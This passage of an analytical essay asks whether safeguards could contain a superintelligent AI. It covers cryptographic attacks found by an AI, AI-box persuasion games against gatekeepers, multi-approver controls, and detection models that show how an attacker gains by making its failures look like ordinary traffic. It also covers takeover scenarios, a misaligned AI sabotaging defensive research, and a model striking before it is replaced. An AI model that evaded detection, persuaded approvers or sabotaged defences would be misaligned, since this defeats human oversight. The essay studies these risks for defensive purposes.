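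*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could use it to attack HAWK, but they had not settled whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that anyone could find. Two copies of the model worked on this idea. One gave up too early, the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management.

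The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The work still grows exponentially with key size, so larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But larger keys would remove most of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. No product used HAWK, and the attack does not work on the other candidates.

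The attack on HAWK shows how weak the evidence for an unproved limit can be. It doesn't refute the hypothesis that safeguards can rest on real limits, because HAWK's hardness was never proved. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Surviving human review therefore shows only that a cipher can withstand human attackers with limited time. No cipher has faced review by a superintelligence, a term Genewein and colleagues reserve for a system that would outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and would do so perhaps ten times faster.

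Some ciphers are probably much safer than others. Green expects symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share the same key, to hold up better than public-key encryption because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical problem with a convenient hidden structure, and only a handful of suitable problems are known. Mythos Preview's results fit this pattern so far. Mythos Preview also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the improved attack is still nowhere near practical. It covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, takes about 2^89 operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice.

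The concern has since spread to encryption already in use. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade immediately. Government agencies said at the same time that AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Alice and Bob would be wise to treat post-quantum algorithms as a layer that may fail, and to save the one-time pad for the few messages that justify the trouble.

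### The people who hold the keys

AIvan does not need to break a cipher if it can persuade Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a route around a protocol. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt risks exposing the attacker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement in a series of role-plays that began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who had to talk to it by text for at least two hours but could refuse to let it out. The gatekeeper gave in three times out of five. The transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell what worked, and five games among people with a shared interest in AI prove little about trained guards. But the results make it hard to argue that a person who has firmly decided to refuse will always do so.

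Larger experiments have measured persuasion with less at stake. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues found that an AI model steered people taking a quiz towards right or wrong answers more effectively than humans who were paid to succeed.

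These models are now well over a year old, so their scores are best read as a minimum. But changing someone's opinion about taxes or their answer in a quiz is much easier than getting an employee to break a rule they understand and hand over a key. On the other hand, the experiments lasted minutes, whereas a real attacker could befriend someone over months, pay them, or impersonate their boss.

The RAND proposal is to require several people to approve a dangerous action, and mathematics can be used to enforce this rule. Suppose the secret that opens a system is a number *S*. A computer picks a random number *a* and gives *S* + *a* to the first person, *S* + 2*a* to the second and *S* + 3*a* to the third. Any two of them can work out *S*. One person alone learns nothing about *S*, because every value of *S* fits their number equally well. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a large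 prime number, like hours on a clock. This secrecy has the same kind of proof as that of the one-time pad.

Nobody can prove how the three people will behave. If AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading each approver, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. Even at the gatekeepers' rate of three in five, the chance would be 22% with three approvers and 0.6% with ten.

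But colleagues rarely make independent mistakes. They read the same emails, trust the same manager and notice when the others have already agreed. Suppose AIvan has a 2% chance of finding a story that convinces everyone at once, such as a fake emergency. Its overall chance of success is then about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the estimate for independent mistakes, and adding more approvers from the same office hardly reduces it. Approvers in different organisations, with separate ways of checking a request, would help more.

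The attacker may also be able to choose whom to approach. If any three of 50 employees can approve an action, and each would independently give in with 10% probability, there is an 89% chance that at least three would give in. So a rule that names three particular people is much stronger than one that accepts any three. But it is less convenient, since one of them may be asleep when the hospital needs an answer. Delay can itself be dangerous if the action is an emergency shutdown.

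### Whether cost and detection are enough

Several of the controls in the AIvan scenario have already failed against humans. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a USB stick. A Faraday shield is no use once an employee takes a phone inside. It would be strange to assume that controls humans have bypassed would stop a superintelligence by default.

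Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that a safeguard can be useful without being impassable. Each layer takes the attacker time, computing power or energy to get past, and gives the defenders more chances to notice. Small chances of success add up over repeated attempts, as they do over many games of chess, so detection can help a lot by stopping the attacker from trying again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most about 0.2%, however many attempts it plans.

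This reply is strong where the attacker has to make attempts that someone could recognise. It is weaker where failed attempts look like ordinary spam, or where AIvan can rehearse in private so that its first visible attempt is a good one. It also assumes that defenders can act on the alarm, since detecting an intruder they cannot remove helps them little.

The scale of the work is a bigger problem. Alice and Bob have one message to protect, whereas a country has weapons, laboratories, water supplies, power stations and millions of cars with software in them. Many of these must stay connected to be useful, and a one-time pad can't stop a pump controller from accepting a harmful command from an authorised computer. Computer-checked proofs can rule out some errors in the controller's software, but only the ones its programmers thought to specify. Engineers would also need to reassess the safeguards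 as AI improved. The work could take years, and it would have to begin before most governments were convinced of the danger.

New science is the hardest case for the hypothesis. A castle builder in 1300 could have calculated how high a wall had to be to defeat any ladder, and the calculation would have stayed correct after cannon arrived, even though cannon could breach the wall. A limit protects only against the routes of attack it covers, and a superintelligence might find one missing from the threat model. Defenders would therefore do best to use such limits where they can list nearly all the routes, as with a small store of secrets or a weapon that needs several physical keys, rather than to protect a whole society, which has far too many routes to list.

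## The balance between attack and defence

A society with too many routes of attack to list cannot give each one a safeguard guaranteed by physics. It has to decide how much to spend on defending each route, and the attacker then decides which to try. Whether the defenders can keep up depends partly on the offence–defence balance, the cost of an attack compared with the cost of defeating it. For land wars, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an invader must spend $3 billion to overcome defences that cost $1 billion, the balance is 3 to 1 in favour of defence.

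A ratio that favours the defender does not guarantee safety, since an invader with $5 billion would still win. The ratio can also change when one side becomes more capable. If better planning let the invader do the same job for $500 million, the balance would be 1 to 2, in favour of attack, even though the defender's army had not changed.

### Why AI has no single balance

Breaking into a computer network is often cheap, but making a machine misbehave in a particular way costs much more, because the attacker has to understand the machine as well as the computer that controls it. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, Rebecca Slayton estimates that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran. The attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less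 than three months. Intelligence was the main expense, because engineers often share what they know about such machines without writing it down.

A review on ISSF, a forum for security studies, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. It is a weak basis for a general claim about cyberattacks, but Slayton concludes that no such claim makes sense and that the balance can be assessed only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific adversaries. A more capable attacker might also spend less than the makers of Stuxnet did, if it could work out for itself how the centrifuges behave. An attacker may also accept an unfavourable cost ratio when the target is valuable enough. Slayton notes that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent on attacking or defending it.

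In biology, having better AI does not necessarily help the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very good protein-prediction model that still cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study according to which attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and add that AI may increase it.

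In computer security, the same tool can help attackers or defenders, so it matters who gets it first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that large American firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview disclosed more flaws in their software, while attackers exploited a smaller share of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Many of these arguments can be true at once, because they concern different targets and aims.

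### Being lucky once

In October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying, but she survived. In a statement later that morning, reprinted by TheJournal.ie, the group said "we only have to be lucky once", while the government would have to be lucky always. People often make the same point about security in general, that a defender must hold everywhere while an attacker needs only one success.

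A defence that stops most attempts will probably still fail if the attacker can try often enough. If a defence stops each attempt 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 20 attempts is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. For a defence that stops 99% of attempts, that chance is about 0.82, but the chance of stopping every attempt falls below one half by the 69th. These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the true rates for an attacker more capable than any human.

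Attack attempts are often far from independent. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) points out that worms and networks of hijacked computers usually repeat one technique, so against a given target either all the attempts work or none do. If one copy of an exploit has a 10% chance of working, twenty copies together still have roughly a 10% chance. If twenty AI agents each invented their own approach, each with a 10% chance, the attacker's overall chance would rise to 88%.

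Defenders can respond by making each attempt pass several defences in a row. If there are *n* of them, and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

In one of Lohn's cases, an attacker makes five attempts against ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, and the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. A million times as many attempts would raise that to near certainty, but about 17 more defences of the same quality would bring it back down, because each extra defence more than doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs. In practice, 17 more defences could make a system very tiresome to use, and it would be hard to find 17 that don't share a weakness.

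Additional routes favour the attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry association, combines this effect with that of layered defences. An attacker must get past every layer on a route but needs only one route to succeed. If a route has three layers that each fail 10% of the time, an attack along it succeeds with probability 0.1%. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 9.5%.

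Some routes are also much better defended than others. In the paper's example, a direct attack on a company's database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. An attack through a developer's home computer, where a password is stored, has a chance of about one in 2,200. Spending more on protecting the database would be almost useless. The company would do much better to refuse all logins from home computers, which removes the weak route instead of adding another layer of defence to it. The Cloud Security Alliance makes clear that the probabilities are invented, but the advice does not depend on their exact values.

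### What detection changes

An attacker who breaks into a network may still be caught. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco reverses the usual claim that an attacker needs to be lucky only once. The intruder has to explore the network, secure lasting access and move between machines without triggering an alert, while the defenders need only one successful intervention. Bianco was writing for Splunk, which sells software for detecting attacks, but the point is sound.

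Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attempt ends the attacker's campaign with probability *d*. An attacker that fails without getting caught is back where it started, so its chance *P* of eventual success satisfies

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*,

which gives

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)).

If *d* is zero, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually, however small *s* is. With *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5, its chance is only about 10%. The table shows how this chance changes if a more capable attacker improves either number. All the values are again illustrative.

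| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*s*) | Chance that a failure ends the campaign (*d*) | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 30% | 5% | 90% |

An attacker could raise *s* by finding better exploits, and lower *d* by making its failures look like ordinary traffic. The odds of eventual success are *s*/(1 − *s*) divided by *d*, so an attacker that cuts *d* to a tenth multiplies its odds by ten, even if *s* stays the same.

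There is a little evidence about both numbers. Mosk mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That puts *s* at around 0.3 for that network, but the test had no active defenders, so *d* was zero. For real attacks, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in March 2026 that current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Neither source covers how well a much stronger model would hide if it tried.

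The formula assumes that an attacker learns nothing from its failures. Lohn drops this assumption in a second model, where a defence that an attacker has broken stays broken until the defenders detect the attacker and repair everything. Suppose there are 15 defences, each takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defenders detect 5% of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance of a breach is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% would cut it to about one in 100 million.

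The same sensitivity can also work against the defenders. If the detection rate were 2.5%, each attacker's chance of getting through unnoticed would rise from about one in 2 million to one in 1,400, and with 100,000 attackers a breach would be almost certain. A small drop in the detection rate, which the attacker is trying to reduce and the defenders can hardly measure, can therefore make a very good defence useless. Lohn also assumes that the attackers don't share what they learn, which is reasonable for rival criminals but not for copies of one AI.

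Another assumption is that an AI that gets caught cannot try again. An AI with copies elsewhere could start a new campaign, and its chance of succeeding at least once would grow with each campaign unless the defenders learned enough from the early ones to stop the rest.

Defenders can learn from attacks on other people, too. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender with many places to protect. If a warning from one place fully improves detection at all the others, the attacker gains no structural advantage from the number of places. Without any such sharing, a fixed defence budget achieves almost nothing at each place once there are enough of them. But detecting a campaign against many organisations requires data from all of them, and each would rather spend on its own protection, which may just send the attacker to a neighbour. Sharing is also little use against the initial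 compromise when an attacker corrupts a supplier's software and the supplier's customers install it automatically.

### One domain may be enough

The single-domain claim is that an attacker needs to be lucky in only one domain of conflict, such as hacking or biological weapons, if victory there is enough to take over. Good defences in the other domains cannot then save the defenders. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of winning in each of four such domains and a 40% chance in a fifth, independently. Its overall chance is about 42%, and making the first four perfectly safe would reduce this only to 40%.

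The logic is hard to fault. One defence can back up another only if the same attack has to get past both. A well-guarded power grid, for example, doesn't make up for a weak defence against pandemics. This is easy to overlook because people like to picture defences as slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice has solid cheese behind it.

The claim is frightening only if some domain really is enough by itself. Designing a pathogen would not be enough, for example, if the AI also had to order the DNA, get someone to grow the organism and release it without anyone noticing. The attacker would then have to beat each of several defences, including screening by DNA suppliers, laboratory checks and early detection of outbreaks. Similarly, hacking a power company would be a disaster but not a takeover if engineers could restore the supply by hand while others looked for the intruder. Layered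 defence can still work if every route to a permanent loss contains several such obstacles and the defenders have time to react when the first one fails.

The obstacles also have to fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates why with a set of AI safety techniques. The probability that all of them fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but it can be as high as one in a hundred if they share the same weakness. If one AI model screened the DNA orders, watched the laboratories and analysed the hospital data, an attacker that could fool the model might get past all three checks with the same trick.

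### When both sides spend more

AI could make both attackers and defenders better at finding software flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that equal growth on both sides can still shift the balance, favouring attackers at first and defenders later.

In their simplest model of hacking, a program has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side puts in enough effort to find *x* of them. The defender misses a share (10 − *x*)/10, so the attacker can expect to have

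*x*(10 − *x*)/10

usable flaws. That is 0.9 when each side finds one flaw and 2.5 when each finds five, so attackers gain from the early improvements. At eight flaws the number is back down to 1.6, and at ten it is zero, because the defender has found everything.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must be able to win at any point it covers fully, and to cover every point if it spends enough. When the defender spends less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. An attack that fails at every point must also fail overall.

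Missile defence probably does not meet the condition of full coverage. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and each side fires ten missiles, two get through on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get through. The defenders could in theory surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed one. More missiles on both sides therefore help the attacker.

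In the hacking model, a defender who reaches the later stage, having found and repaired all ten flaws, is safe from this kind of attack even if the attacker is far more capable. Before that stage, a capability gap matters a lot. If the defender finds five flaws and the attacker finds ten instead of five, the number of usable flaws doubles from 2.5 to 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers' and defenders' automated tools may find the same flaws, which would help defenders. But an attacker with a better AI would presumably find some that the defenders' tools miss.

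Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study the repair of weaknesses in AI systems. They prove that defenders eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, every unblocked attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work and later updates don't undo them. Real software keeps changing, so the last condition may not hold. If there were 1,000 attacks and each had a 5% chance of being found and repaired every week, their bound gives at least a 99% chance that defenders would have blocked them all after 225 weeks, or just over four years. If AI raised the weekly chance to 50%, 17 weeks would be enough.

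The result is weaker when the number of possible attacks grows without limit. Defenders may eventually block each attack, but at any given moment some attack can still be open, and a persistent attacker needs to find only one. To approach the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, defenders therefore have to find flaws faster than programmers add them, which may require programmers to write new code more carefully or add less of it.

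*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organisations that invest in security. Large technology firms already do. A small hospital that changes nothing would have the same defences against better attackers, and more investment elsewhere would not protect it.

### Whether the balance really changes

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies to Maxwell Tabarrok, who thinks people are too quick to expect new technology to upset the balance between attack and defence. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. Cyberattacks still happen but have not overwhelmed the internet, though someone in 1970 might have expected disaster on learning that terrorists would one day carry such powerful computers in their pockets. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold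 without a noticeable increase in biological attacks.

Tabarrok's longest data series covers war deaths as a share of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. A possible explanation is that every attacker also has something to defend. Invaders must hold the land they have taken, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also creates problems for its users. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

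However, war deaths are a poor measure of the balance. The reply points out that strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Territory might be a better measure, and four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, which suggests that conquest has often succeeded. The worst wars have also become deadlier. No war between 1400 and 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several in each later century did. One reader objected that this may only show that more countries now fight at the same time. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5% of the population at home but hardly affected the global rate.

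More importantly, an attacker needs only a brief advantage if the defender's loss is permanent, as it was for many conquered states. A balance that is stable on average over the long run is therefore little reassurance. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a reason to expect a period when attackers have the advantage in computer security, since better tools may help them before they help defenders.

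Tabarrok's explanation for the stability also applies less well to AI. States usually copy each other's weapons eventually, which gives an inventor a reason to develop defences against its own inventions. An AI might use science that people could not understand in time to copy, or weapons that only an AI could operate. It would still have some reason to develop defences, because it would have data centres and power supplies to protect. But none of the wars since 1400 involved an opponent more capable than every human army, so we can infer little from their death rates about how long such an opponent would need its advantage to last.

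## Using AI to defend against AI

People could use AI to defend themselves against a hostile AI, which would narrow the capability gap. Defensive AI means AI systems that follow their operators' intentions and help them find weaknesses, detect attacks or stop hostile AI.

Banks already use simple AI defences, such as models that flag suspicious payments within milliseconds. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes similar models for power grids and DNA manufacturers. On power grids, they would learn the normal readings and flag unusual voltages. At DNA manufacturers, they would compare every order with known pathogens.

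A defensive AI must meet four conditions to stop an adversary more capable than any human. Its operators must be able to trust it, it must be nearly as capable as the attacker, it must be in place before the attack, and it must have permission to act. These conditions conflict. A developer that spends six months checking whether its system is trustworthy may fall six months behind one that doesn't. And if the developer misses a flaw, a system with permission to enter anyone's computer can do far more damage than one without it.

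### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. *Beyond Defensive Technology* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wanted society to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin puts more weight on speeding up the protective ones. He prefers defences that make everyone harder to hurt, such as clean indoor air and secure software, over a central authority that watches everyone for signs of danger.

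He applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, misaligned American and Chinese AIs hand power to a joint successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray.

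Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the attacker's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's stay about the same, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

Buterin's estimate for disease is the most concrete part of the case. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that people staying at home within hours of being infected, because they learned of it that quickly, could cut it threefold, and that stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. That would just about stop measles, which spreads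 about as easily as any known disease and passes from one person to roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20, and a tenfold cut would leave measles spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap, but cleaner air in offices adds little when infected people are already at home.

An attacker could design a pathogen more contagious than measles, or release one in so many places that it hardly needed to spread. Buterin proposes monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, so that a pathogen spreading unnoticed would be detected before it reached everyone. He thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't expect humans to win outright even with this monitoring.

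Deterrence is less likely to work on an AI with little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model which expects its developer to replace it within months may have to strike as soon as it has any chance of winning.

In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win in the end for much the same reason as Garfinkel and Dafoe. Once developers have bug-finding tools as good as the attackers', they can find the bugs before releasing the code. His evidence from past trends is thin, just a graph of falling bug rates from an AI research tool. His better argument concerns the scenario's 100 million superintelligent AI copies, which think at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario describes.

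To defend against AI persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. Someone facing a brilliant persuader would then have an adviser almost as brilliant. The scenario doesn't leave enough time for everyone to adopt one, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

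Buterin himself says that all of this depends on three preconditions. The leading AI must not control every police force and army, it must be unable to hack and disable all other defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and admits that his case is stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

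### Whether a loyal AI would exist

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. He also agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack by organising careful preparations. But the scenario contains no such rival. The leading American company wrongly believes it has aligned its AI, and the leading Chinese company has raced just as hard and made the same mistake. Smaller firms have merged with the leaders or gone out of business. Someone might eventually work out how to build a trustworthy system, but by then the leading AI could be using regulation and distractions to hold them back.

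Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI would lose to a hostile one if it trailed by six months. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months is short compared with the years it takes to roll out physical infrastructure.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. When Buterin wrote, the length of task that AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(6/7)). If AI sped up its own development until that length doubled every month, agents with the same lead could complete tasks 64 times as long (2^6). Davidson's point would still apply to an attacker that needed factories and robots, but not to one that could win by hacking.

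Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months, which would put the safest developer outside that group.

A misaligned AI could also sabotage the defence from within. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that AI would be inventing the protective technologies in Buterin's plan. If one of these technologies might block a takeover, the AI could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Davidson suggested testing for this by having the company ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts independently draw up their own list. If the experts' list includes an excellent idea that the AI left out, the company has some evidence of sabotage and can train against it.

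Kokotajlo doubts that such evidence would persuade anyone. He argues that outside experts could list many things OpenAI should be doing to prevent a concentration of power, and that OpenAI isn't doing most of them, yet people don't conclude that the company is evil. An AI could likewise fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered. After a reply from another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, he accepted that the test might work if everyone at the company already distrusted the AI, but in the scenario the company's leaders trust the AI.

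Perhaps the most practical reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One example doesn't prove much, but Buterin's argument is mostly about what defenders could build, and someone still has to want a defence early enough to fund it. Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of the scenario up to about 2035, and predicted that he would struggle to explain who builds the loyal advisers and when.

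Defence can also fail even when every protection works. In Kokotajlo's example, France secures its power grid and networks against superintelligent hacking but still loses to an army of robots built with the industry of both the United States and China.

Barnett and Scher raise a different problem, which would remain even if every AI followed its operator's orders. Once dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists, threats of retaliation won't stop people who are willing to die, so defenders need an actual defence against each weapon. Buterin's lower standard, that an attack should at least partly fail, would not deter such people either, because they might be satisfied with killing a tenth of the population. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology could prevent some disasters, and that controls on the supply of dangerous materials would make the strategy more workable, but they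 consider it reckless to rely on the strategy in every domain.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders are in a much better position when the attacker's AI is older. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually reach a given level of ability later than the leading closed models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

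Toner argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. A government can therefore keep track of who is building the most advanced systems, but it has little hope of permanently restricting an ability such as helping a novice hack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

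Recent measurements put open-weight models four to ten months behind closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model released four months before it.

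In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, so the lag may not be shrinking steadily. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The results may differ because developers can train on material resembling the public tests, which would make open models look less far behind than they are.

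Defenders cannot use all the time before an open model matches the leading one. Suppose that takes six months. If the leading model's developer needs a month to recognise the danger and two more to give a software supplier access, and the supplier then takes two months to repair its product, a hospital has one month left to install the update. Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

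Toner would also use the time for defences other than AI tools. Governments could teach power and water companies about the coming attacks, plan how the economy would recover from a large one, stockpile masks, expand disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. They could also gain more time by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, or by delaying the release of open models that have them. Z.ai delayed one such model, GLM-5.3, in August to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The planned delay was two weeks, which is much too little time to rebuild a water company's network.

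Even with longer delays, Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument. An adaptation buffer protects against people whose tools are months behind the defenders', so it would not protect against a hostile system that is the most advanced model in the world.

### Who gets the better tools

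Differential access means giving defenders better AI than attackers can get. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out three versions for different levels of risk. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities for everyone and manage access to medium-risk ones, giving certain defenders priority. They would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, but still give them to selected defenders early enough to prepare.

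Leading AI companies already restrict some of their best hacking models in this way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that this gives them new influence over which defenders get the strongest tools. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved than large technology firms, and that AI companies choose who gets access without seeing the classified intelligence about who is likely to attack. An article in War on the Rocks proposes giving qualified defenders in government and infrastructure full-strength tools, logging how they use them, and creating a fast way to admit more defenders in an emergency.

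Getting defensive AI tools to everyone else is harder. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the security executive Jaya Baloo argues that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and the rest. *The dual use gap* adds that small organisations, local governments and volunteers who maintain open-source software may lack both the tools and the expertise to use them.

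Access is also of little use to an organisation with nobody to act on what the model finds. According to Lawfare, neither Anthropic's small group of partners nor OpenAI's broader programme comes with a concrete plan for turning access into protection where it is most needed.

With open models, nobody has to choose which defenders get access, because every defender can have one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face also employs many AI engineers, so its success is weak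 evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

### Permission to act

A hostile AI can hack, steal and blackmail, but a defensive AI's owners must answer to the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes this asymmetry and compares the legal forms a defensive AI might take.

A defensive AI operating as a security company could protect its clients' machines but do little on anyone else's. As a police force, it could go further, but only within its own country and only after the attacker had broken a law, so it would have no reason to intervene against an AI that gained power through legal persuasion. As an army or secret service, it could act abroad at the risk of starting a war. If it ran the state, it could do whatever the constitution allowed, but citizens might reasonably want to vote before giving it that role.

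If a company's AI escapes against the company's wishes, the company can invite others to stop it. If the owner wants the AI to take over, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, the defenders need legal authority to override the owner.

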